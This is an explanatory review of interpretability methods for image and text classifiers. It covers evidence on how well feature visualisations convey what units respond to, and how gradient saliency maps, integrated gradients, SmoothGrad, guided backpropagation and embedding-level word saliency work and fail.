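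In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when the references were images synthesised by the 2017 method, and in 92% when they were real photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs in the comparable condition. With only one reference image, it was about 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and results were much the same for random units as for those that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable.

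Synthesised images thus contain information about a unit, but less than the photographs they were supposed to improve on. The test images were also photographs, which may have given the photographic references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test is appropriate because people want to know how a network treats natural images. The task was also easy, because each pair consisted of one photograph from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. Accuracy with both kinds of reference would probably be lower for photographs in between, and the experiment doesn't show how the two would compare.

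In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. Choosing between two different photographs may require only a sense of resemblance, so they used two copies of one photograph that strongly activated the unit. Each copy had a 90-by-90-pixel square covered, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face, a reference image that isolates the eye should help.

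The team recruited 50 people online for each kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised images | 66–67% |

Synthesised images helped somewhat, but not significantly more than the alternatives. Participants without references presumably reached 60% by making sensible guesses, for instance that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky.

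Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything in some of the reference photographs except the patch that mattered most to the unit, which nearly gave away the answer for similar images. Yet these photographs were no more useful than the other reference images. People may struggle to apply any reference image in this task, in which case the task could hide a real difference between the methods. Even so, the result does not support the claim that synthesised images are better at showing people causes.

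### Comparing synthesised and natural images layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested the network itself, without human participants. If a synthesised cat shows how Inception-V1 recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity with the Spearman correlation, which compares how the units rank by activation for two inputs. They did this at each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, for ten randomly chosen classes with ten synthesised images each.

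They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between synthesised images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and increased only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, cat photographs were no more similar to synthesised cats than to photographs of flowers or pizza.

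Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a class image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch extended into middle layers whose units respond to parts of objects. They also considered whether the synthesised images were just unfamiliar to the network, using two other sets of photographs for comparison. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set showing the same classes, and NINCO shows things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within either set resembled each other more than synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though synthesised images may be less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO.

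Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these synthesised images do not explain how a network processes natural ones. The evidence is strong for class images made by this method in Inception-V1, the only network they tested here. They did not test images from a generator, which are more realistic and might score higher. Even a high-scoring image could mislead people about what a unit detects, for example if the image showed a cow on grass but the unit responded only to grass.

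### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a user could learn from such images in the best case. They treat a unit as a function f from images to activations, with all pixel values and activations between 0 and 1. Suppose the search works perfectly, so the user knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The user must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

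Guessing that f(x) is midway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The same holds for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. Users also have no guaranteed way to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

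The proof compares two functions that are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. The second starts rising at x = 0, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the values are 0 and 1, so any single guess for the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

| What the user knows about f | Can the two extremes guarantee a prediction of f(x)? |
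|---|---|
| Nothing, or that f is a neural network | No |
| f is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No |
| f changes slowly, with a known limit on its slope | Only whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum, if the limit is small |
| f is linear in two or more inputs | No |
| f is linear in one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

It may seem odd that linear functions of several inputs are unreadable, when the class image of a linear score is simply w/(2λ). The penalty makes the difference. Take the functions

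f(x1, x2) = 0.9·x1 − 0.1·x2 + 0.1

g(x1, x2) = 0.1·x1 − 0.9·x2 + 0.9

With inputs between 0 and 1, f and g both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), although at (1, 1) f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. An unpenalised search therefore reveals only the signs of the weights. With λ = 1/2 and inputs free to be negative, the penalised search ends at the weights of each function, (0.9, −0.1) for f and (0.1, −0.9) for g. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions readable in this way. So, at least in the linear case, a regulariser can add information about the function as well as assumptions about images.

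The theorem shows that a correct reading can't be guaranteed, because for every function a user reads correctly there is another with the same extremes for which the same reading is wrong. It doesn't show how often training produces functions of the second kind. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The 82% accuracy in the experiment of Borowski and colleagues is compatible with the theorem, and suggests that many units of Inception-V1 can be read correctly, at least for photographs at the extremes of the units' range.

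If simpler functions are easier to interpret, people should find it easier to interpret units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which earlier experiments had measured human accuracy. They started a search for each unit from the photographs that activated it most, and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between the first steps. Units with smaller angles tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy. A second measure, how far the whole search path deviated from a straight line, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02), and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

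In a separate demonstration, a network was altered so that visualisations of its last layer showed arbitrary pictures. Its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

### Using a synthesised image as a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. One example in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues is a network that recognises activities such as basketball in videos. The videos they synthesised for it were sequences of unrelated frames, which suggested that the network did not use the order of events. To test this, they shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's top predictions stayed much the same.

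The second concerns a network that writes captions for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make it produce a caption about a bird sitting on a branch, and got images of branches without birds. The cause could have been the generator, the search or the captioning network. To find out which, they used an image editor to erase the bird from a real photograph that the network had correctly described as a bird on a branch, and the new caption still mentioned a bird.

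## Why are plain gradient maps noisy or blank, and what do the modified methods change?

Saliency maps often look noisy, like the images that gradient ascent produces from the same gradients when no regulariser smooths them. Bright specks cover areas that seem irrelevant, such as an empty sky, while parts of the object stay dark. The specks and the dark areas have different causes, and most later methods address only one.

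### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so a saliency map would be black. But x is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to show that plain gradients fail a basic requirement. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the output differs too, that feature should get a non-zero score.

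Researchers call this problem saturation. Suppose a unit's output rises with the number of patches of striped fur in a photograph but levels off at ten. In a photograph with thirty patches, slightly changing any one of them doesn't change the output, so no gradient passes through the unit, even though the fur produced its whole output. Differentiating the class score instead of the probability avoids saturation in the softmax, but units inside the network can still saturate.

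An inactive ReLU can have the same effect, as it did for x1 at (1, 1) in the two-input network from the first section. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that an inactive unit still carries information, because the output would be different if the unit were active.

A map can also look blank because of how software displays it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest. If the largest derivative sets the brightness scale, almost all the other pixels appear black. They capped the values at the 99th percentile, which is enough to make the other pixels visible.

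### Noise

The specks come from derivatives that change sharply between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues showed this by moving in small steps from a photograph to a copy with a tiny amount of random noise added. People could not have told the images apart, and the network classified them all correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly along the way, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

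A made-up score with one input shows how this can happen:

S(x) = x + 0.003·sin(1000x)

The score never differs from x by more than 0.003, so a graph of it would look like a straight line with slope 1. Its derivative is 1 + 3·cos(1000x), which ranges from −2 to 4, and changing x by about 0.003 can move it from one extreme to the other. The derivative at a single point is therefore a poor guide to how the score behaves over any larger distance.

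*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region. It jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly.

The specks need not be errors, since backpropagation computes the derivatives correctly and adversarial examples show that networks do respond to tiny, scattered changes. It is unclear whether this sensitivity has anything to do with why the network recognised the object. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the scattered pixels are central to the decision or essentially meaningless. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, lean towards the first view and write that ReLU networks sometimes rely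 on individual pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the question as unsettled.

### Changing the backward pass

One way to get clearer pictures is to change backpropagation itself. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a unit in a hidden layer. They ran the photograph through the network, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back towards the pixels through what they called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It reverses each layer in three steps:

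1. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area. The deconvnet puts the value it receives back at the position of that maximum, which the forward pass has recorded in a "switch".
2. It sets negative values to zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that their reconstructions shouldn't be either.
3. It applies the layer's filters in flipped form.

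The pictures showed that the first layer of an earlier network design captured very coarse and very fine detail but little in between, and that its large step between filter positions caused artefacts in the second layer. Using smaller filters and a smaller step reduced both problems and improved accuracy.

Simonyan and colleagues then compared the deconvnet with ordinary backpropagation, layer by layer. Backpropagation through a convolution also uses the flipped filters, and backpropagation through max-pooling also sends the signal to the position of the maximum. The two procedures differ only at the ReLU. If z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R is the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass, then

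gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0

deconvnet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the two conditions and passes the signal only if both z and R are positive. The table shows the rules applied to three units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | 2 | −1 | 3 |
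| Backward signal R | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Unit 1 is active, so the gradient includes it, but both modified rules drop it because it lowers the score. Unit 2 is inactive, so a small change in its input would have no effect, yet the deconvnet still passes its signal on.

Springenberg and colleagues needed guided backpropagation because their network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet did not produce recognisable structure for the higher layers, but guided backpropagation produced sharp images. It also produced cleaner images than the deconvnet in a network with max-pooling. They noted that neither modified rule computes a true gradient.

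Neither rule fixes saturation. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function subtracts the ReLU's output, so the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, and both rules discard it. They return 0 at x = 2 and also at x = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1.

### How a clear picture can come from random weights

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image, even though its maps seem to show which details a network uses. They first analysed a random-weight network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer for the class scores. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for every class. The plain gradient returns random noise.

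A two-pixel patch with values (1, 0) illustrates the reason. Suppose the layer has two copies of each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one copy has weight 1 in the class score and the other has weight −1. A filter is active if its weighted sum over the patch is positive, so only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active.

The gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight, and the copies cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weight and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. Active filters resemble the patch on average, so adding them with only positive weights tends to reproduce it. Guided backpropagation would give the same result for another class with the two weights swapped.

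The deconvnet also drops the negative weights, but it ignores which filters are active, so it adds up all four filters with positive weight, which gives (0, 0). Max-pooling changes this, because the recorded maxima usually belong to active units. Nie and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network without max-pooling, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. With max-pooling, the deconvnet did too.

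The reconstruction also depends on small filters. Each covers few pixels, so a moderate number of random filters can reconstruct each patch. In a fully connected network, every unit covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a reduced image, such a network gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

A trained network reconstructs the image only partly. Its filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns disappear. This can leave a crisp outline on an empty background, which looks like an explanation. Nie and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the class, using 10,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16, a widely used classifier. For each image they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them, which was much larger for plain gradients than for either modified rule.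 They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The plain saliency map changed considerably, while the two modified maps hardly changed.

For trained networks, these measurements are more convincing than the theory, because the proof covers only random weights. To extend the proof to trained networks, Nie and colleagues observed that two units in the first fully connected layer had similar distributions of weights, and inferred that their maps would be nearly the same. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and attach them to different features. The measurements also don't show that plain gradients are right, since plain maps changed with the class even in the random network, where they were pure noise.

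The result is less damaging to Zeiler and Fergus's original use of the deconvnet. They asked which part of a photograph activated a hidden unit, and a reconstruction of that part is a reasonable answer. When they covered the region shown in the reconstruction with a grey square, the activity in the corresponding feature map dropped sharply.

### Gradient times input

The remaining methods keep the true gradient but combine it with the input or with gradients at other inputs. The table compares them on the saturation example and on the two-input network, whose output at (4, 1) is 7.

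| Method | Backward passes | Saturation example at x = 2 | Two-input network at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | (3, −5) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | (12, −5) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 20 to 300 | 1 | (12, −5) |
| SmoothGrad, noise level 0.3 | about 50 | about 0 | about (3, −5) |

Gradient times input gives the score

x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

to input i. *Not Just a Black Box* interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero (with the sign reversed, since a positive contribution would be lost). The estimate assumes that zero means "absent" and that the gradient stays the same all the way there. It doesn't repair saturation, because a zero gradient stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

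Multiplying the gradient by the image usually makes the map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. If black has the value 0, the product is also 0 at every black pixel, so the map will leave out a black ball on a white background even when the classifier recognises the ball.

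### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the saturation example, with baseline 0, it moves from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so its integral over α is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the total increase in f.

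The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Computers approximate the integral by a sum over equally spaced points, each of which takes one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to keep the error within 5%, and they recommend checking that the scores add up. In the saturation example, 20 points give 0.9 and 200 give 0.99 if the derivative at the kink is set to zero.

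In the two-input network, integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same result because the network has no biases, so its gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. With a baseline of zero, the two methods can differ in a ReLU network only if the network has biases.

A different baseline can change the scores. With the baseline (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the first unit of the two-input network is active only in the second half of the path, and the scores become (6, 0) instead of (12, −5). They add up to 6 instead of 7 because the output is 1 at the new baseline and 0 at the old one. The second input scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. For the same reason, black pixels score zero with a black baseline, so the black ball disappears here too.

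Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A low score isn't enough, because an adversarial example can also score near zero, and its hidden pattern would affect the explanation if it were used as the baseline. They acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also qualify, though a black image may show edges more cleanly.

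They argue that experiments can't show whether an explanation is bad or the model is behaving badly, so they base their case for the method on axioms, properties that any method should have. One is completeness. Another, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. A third requires a score of zero for any input the function doesn't depend on. Sarpong and Commey note that plain gradients satisfy the last two but not completeness.

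The only methods that satisfy both these axioms and linearity are those that integrate gradients along some path, which need not be straight. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of each network's scores. The straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) is one of several later works that look for sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

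The axioms rule out some inconsistencies, but people can still disagree about which of the methods that satisfy them divides the output fairly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output, 1, to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the path. Averaging over paths that change one input at a time gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients also assume that gradients at the intermediate points are informative, but an intermediate point such as a nearly black photograph may be unlike anything in the training data.

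The explanation did help researchers find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, which prompted the researchers to look for a cause. They confirmed the fault from the network's design, which didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

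### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, addresses noise. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_j ∇S(x + ε_j)

Each ε_j is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond n = 50, so the method needs about 50 backward passes.

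For S(x) = x + 0.003·sin(1000x), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spans more than one full oscillation. Averaging the derivative over this noise cancels nearly all of the oscillating part and leaves a value close to 1, the slope that the graph appears to have. An average over 50 samples would still typically be off by about 0.3, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

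The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the score averaged over noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey point out that this holds only if the derivatives are averaged with their signs. If an irrelevant pixel's derivative swings between −3 and 3 like a cosine, its signed average is close to zero, but the average of its absolute values is about 1.9, so averaging absolute values would leave the pixel bright.

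Whether to explain the smoothed function depends on the purpose. As σ shrinks, the smoothed function approaches the original score and the map becomes noisy again. A larger σ gives a steadier map, but of a function that resembles the network less. Smoothing is unsuitable for studying how vulnerable a classifier is to tiny input changes, because it averages out their effects. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation unless the added noise is large enough to reach inputs where the function isn't flat.

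The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input can also push pixel values outside their valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, half of the noisy copies of a black pixel have a negative value. For a mid-grey pixel and a σ of 0.15, fewer than one copy in a thousand is out of range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts their share at up to about 12.6%.

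Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye across 200 random images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than plain or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave sharper maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds. It was also the worst at distinguishing two objects in one photograph, which fits the later analysis by Nie and colleagues. These comparisons are evidence only that SmoothGrad maps are easier to read. Smoothing integrated gradients in the same way addresses both noisy and blank maps but multiplies the computation, since 50 noisy copies with 50 points each need 2,500 backward passes.

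### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM differentiates the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. It averages each map's gradient into one weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that feature maps carry more information about the class than single pixels do, but the result is only as detailed as the chosen layer, which is much coarser than the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that such smoothing reduces faithfulness.

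Layer-wise relevance propagation sends the score itself backwards and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass and can give a non-zero score where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods violate implementation invariance, because the chain rule doesn't generally hold for finite differences.

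### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradients

Another option is to change the network instead of the explanation method. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made plain gradient maps cleaner. Adversarial training instead searches for the small change to each training image that increases the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image. Its purpose is to make networks harder to fool, but researchers noticed that it also produces saliency maps that have fewer bright pixels and follow the object more closely.

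The linear approximation suggests why. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. The most harmful change moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction that hurts, so it shifts the score by

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|)

where w is the input gradient. To resist the attack, training has to keep this sum of absolute values small. Such a penalty favours gradients with many zeros. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) have the same squared length, 1, but their sums of absolute values are 2 and 1. The attack does twice as much damage to the first.

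In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this intuition for two-layer ReLU networks. As the amount of data and the number of units grow and the attacks shrink at a suitable rate, adversarial training selects, in the limit, a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among all such classifiers, has the smallest combination of complexity and average sum of absolute derivatives. In their two-dimensional illustration, some areas contain no information about which boundary between the classes is best. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary there, while adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two inputs matters.

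The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and its objective matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions. Lunk and colleagues also found in experiments that adversarial training reduced the average sum of absolute derivatives. The explanation is plausible for larger networks too, since the linear-approximation argument doesn't depend on depth.

If adversarial training can remove much of the noise while the formula for the map stays the same, that noise must come from the trained network, not from differentiation. But a clean map from an adversarially trained network doesn't explain what the ordinary network did.

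The new network is usually less accurate as well. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's early feature maps. They used images from Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (a small part of ImageNet). For plain gradient maps, they measured concentration with the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the importance, and how much a map changes relative to the change in the class scores, where lower is better. Except for accuracy, the figures are averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

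| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Concentration | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative change in map | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Concentration | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative change in map | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
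| | Concentration | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative change in map | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much more concentrated on the first two collections but barely on ImageNette, where accuracy fell the most. With random noise added to the images, the maps changed less than the ordinary network's, but they changed more relative to the change in the scores. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this higher ratio as a loss of stability. It may also have risen because adversarial training makes the scores change less, which would raise the ratio even if the maps changed no more than before. Blurring lowered the ratio on all three collections, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and never to the level of the ordinary network.

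## How are gradients turned into scores for words?

A derivative with respect to a word has no obvious meaning, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. "Hate" can only be replaced by another word, such as "dislike", or removed.

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents it. Every step after the look-up is differentiable, so one backward pass gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every number in every embedding.

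Each word gets as many derivatives as its embedding has dimensions. With 60-dimensional embeddings, the four-word sentence "I hate the movie" has 240 derivatives. To highlight words, researchers have to reduce each word's derivatives to a single score, and the choice of method can change which word scores highest.

### The formulation of Li and colleagues

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the linear approximation of Simonyan and colleagues to embeddings. If e stands for the embeddings of the input and c for a class, then

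S_c(e) ≈ w(e)ᵀe + b, where w(e) = ∂S_c/∂e

and the saliency is |w(e)|, the absolute value of each derivative. An earlier paper, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014), had already ranked words and sentences by gradients.

Li and colleagues describe |w(e)| as showing how much each dimension contributes to the decision, but it measures sensitivity, not contribution.

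For a sentiment classifier, they displayed the saliency as a grid with one row per word and one column per embedding dimension. They averaged over dimensions only for a second model, which had 1,000 dimensions. The grid is hard to read because single dimensions of an embedding have no interpretable meaning, as Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) point out in *Saliency Learning*.

Li and colleagues define saliency on the class score but describe their sentiment plots as derivatives of the loss. For a softmax classifier, the usual loss is −log p_c, and its gradient is the probability gradient divided by −p_c. A loss map therefore ranks words in the same order as a probability map, and both give zero saliency to a word that raises every class's score equally. The loss gradient also shrinks as p_c approaches 1, so its size can't be compared fairly between a confident prediction and an uncertain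 one.

In a two-class model that computes one score and turns it into a probability, the gradients of the score, the probability and the loss differ only by a factor that all words share, so all three give the same ranking of words by magnitude. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested such models and found that using probabilities instead of scores made little difference to plain gradients but changed the results of integrated gradients, presumably because the factor varies along the path from the baseline. To avoid ambiguity about which quantity to differentiate, *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (Tixier, 2017) specifies backpropagating from the prediction, not the loss. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) specifies the score before the softmax.

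The formula also requires a class c. Li and colleagues use the gold label, which is the correct answer recorded in the dataset. When the model is right, this is also the predicted class. When the model labels a negative review as positive, the gold-label map shows which words affect the score for "negative", but someone investigating the error would usually start with the score for "positive". New text has no gold label. The gold label does suit comparisons with human judgement. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare saliency scores with the words that annotators marked as reasons for the correct answer.

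Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, inverted the network's prediction and computed the loss as if the inverted label were correct, which makes the loss as large as possible. With two classes, the loss gradient for the predicted class has the factor 1 − p_c, where p_c is that class's predicted probability, while the gradient for the opposite class has the factor p_c. At p_c = 0.99, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. The words rank in the same order by gradient magnitude with either label, but the gradient for the opposite class doesn't vanish when the model is confident.

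### Reducing a vector to one score

Suppose word A has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4), and word B has the embedding (0.1, −0.5) and the gradient (0.6, 0.6).

| Reduction | How to compute it | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Average the absolute derivatives | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| L1 norm | Add the absolute derivatives | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| L2 norm | Square the derivatives, add them, take the root | 0.50 | 0.85 |
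| Plain mean | Average the derivatives with their signs | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Dot product | Multiply each derivative by the embedding's value, then add | 1.00 | −0.24 |

The first four reductions put B ahead of A. The dot product puts A ahead and gives B a negative score.

The mean absolute value and the L1 norm produce the same ranking because all embeddings in a model have the same number of dimensions. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the model's output can rise as the word's embedding moves. The L1 and L2 norms can rank words differently. For example, the gradient (1, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (0.6, 0.6) but a smaller L1 norm. One argument for the L2 norm is that a word's score shouldn't depend on the choice of axes, since single dimensions mean nothing by themselves. Rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the model's predictions and the L2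 norms unchanged but alters the L1 norms.

The plain mean is hard to justify. A gradient of (0.5, −0.5) gets a score of zero although the model is sensitive to the word. The mean is proportional to the effect of adding the same small amount to every dimension, which doesn't correspond to any change of word. Ghaeini and colleagues use the sum of the derivatives, which differs from the mean only in scale. They train models so that words marked as evidence for a class get a positive sum. In their ordinarily trained models, only 48% to 62% of the marked words had a positive sum, depending on the dataset, which is close to chance. The sign of the sum may carry little information, or the models may have relied on other words.

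The dot product is gradient times input, added up over the dimensions of one word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish it from the L2 norm in the same way that sensitivity differs from contribution. (They reserve the term "saliency" for contribution, whereas Li and colleagues use it for the size of the gradient.)

The choice between the L2 norm and the dot product can reverse a conclusion. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by the dot product. A developer who suspected that the model associated the name with a sentiment wouldn't know whether the example supported the suspicion. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) give a milder case in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Every method they compared marked "questionable" as important in a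 review, but among the gradient methods only the dot product showed that the word counted against a positive prediction. A norm can't show this because it is never negative. Even so, the L2 norm beats the dot product in some tests of which words a model relies on.

### The dot product as a derivative

There is a way to define the derivative with respect to the word itself, and it leads to the dot product. Represent the word by a one-hot vector z, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the word that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. If the matrix E holds the embedding of every token as a column, then looking up the embedding is the same as computing e = Ez. Write g for the gradient with respect to e. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the entry for token v is

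∂S/∂z_v = Σ_j (∂S/∂e_j)·E_jv = g·e_v

where e_v is the embedding of v. For the word that is actually present, this is the dot product of its gradient and its own embedding.

Denil and colleagues derived this result and then took the absolute value, which discards the sign. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used the same derivation for translation models and kept the sign, an approach they consider more principled than averaging absolute values. They also explain that only the entry for the present word should count, because a 0 in the one-hot vector means only that a different word is there, whereas a pixel value of 0 means black, and a black region can carry information.

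Lowering the present word's entry from 1 to 0 shrinks its embedding to the zero vector. The dot product therefore estimates how much the score would fall if the zero vector replaced the word's embedding. No word has that embedding, so it may never have appeared in training. Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients on text raises the same problem. Bastings and colleagues list the zero vector, the average embedding and the embedding of a token that stands for an unknown or hidden word as possible baselines.

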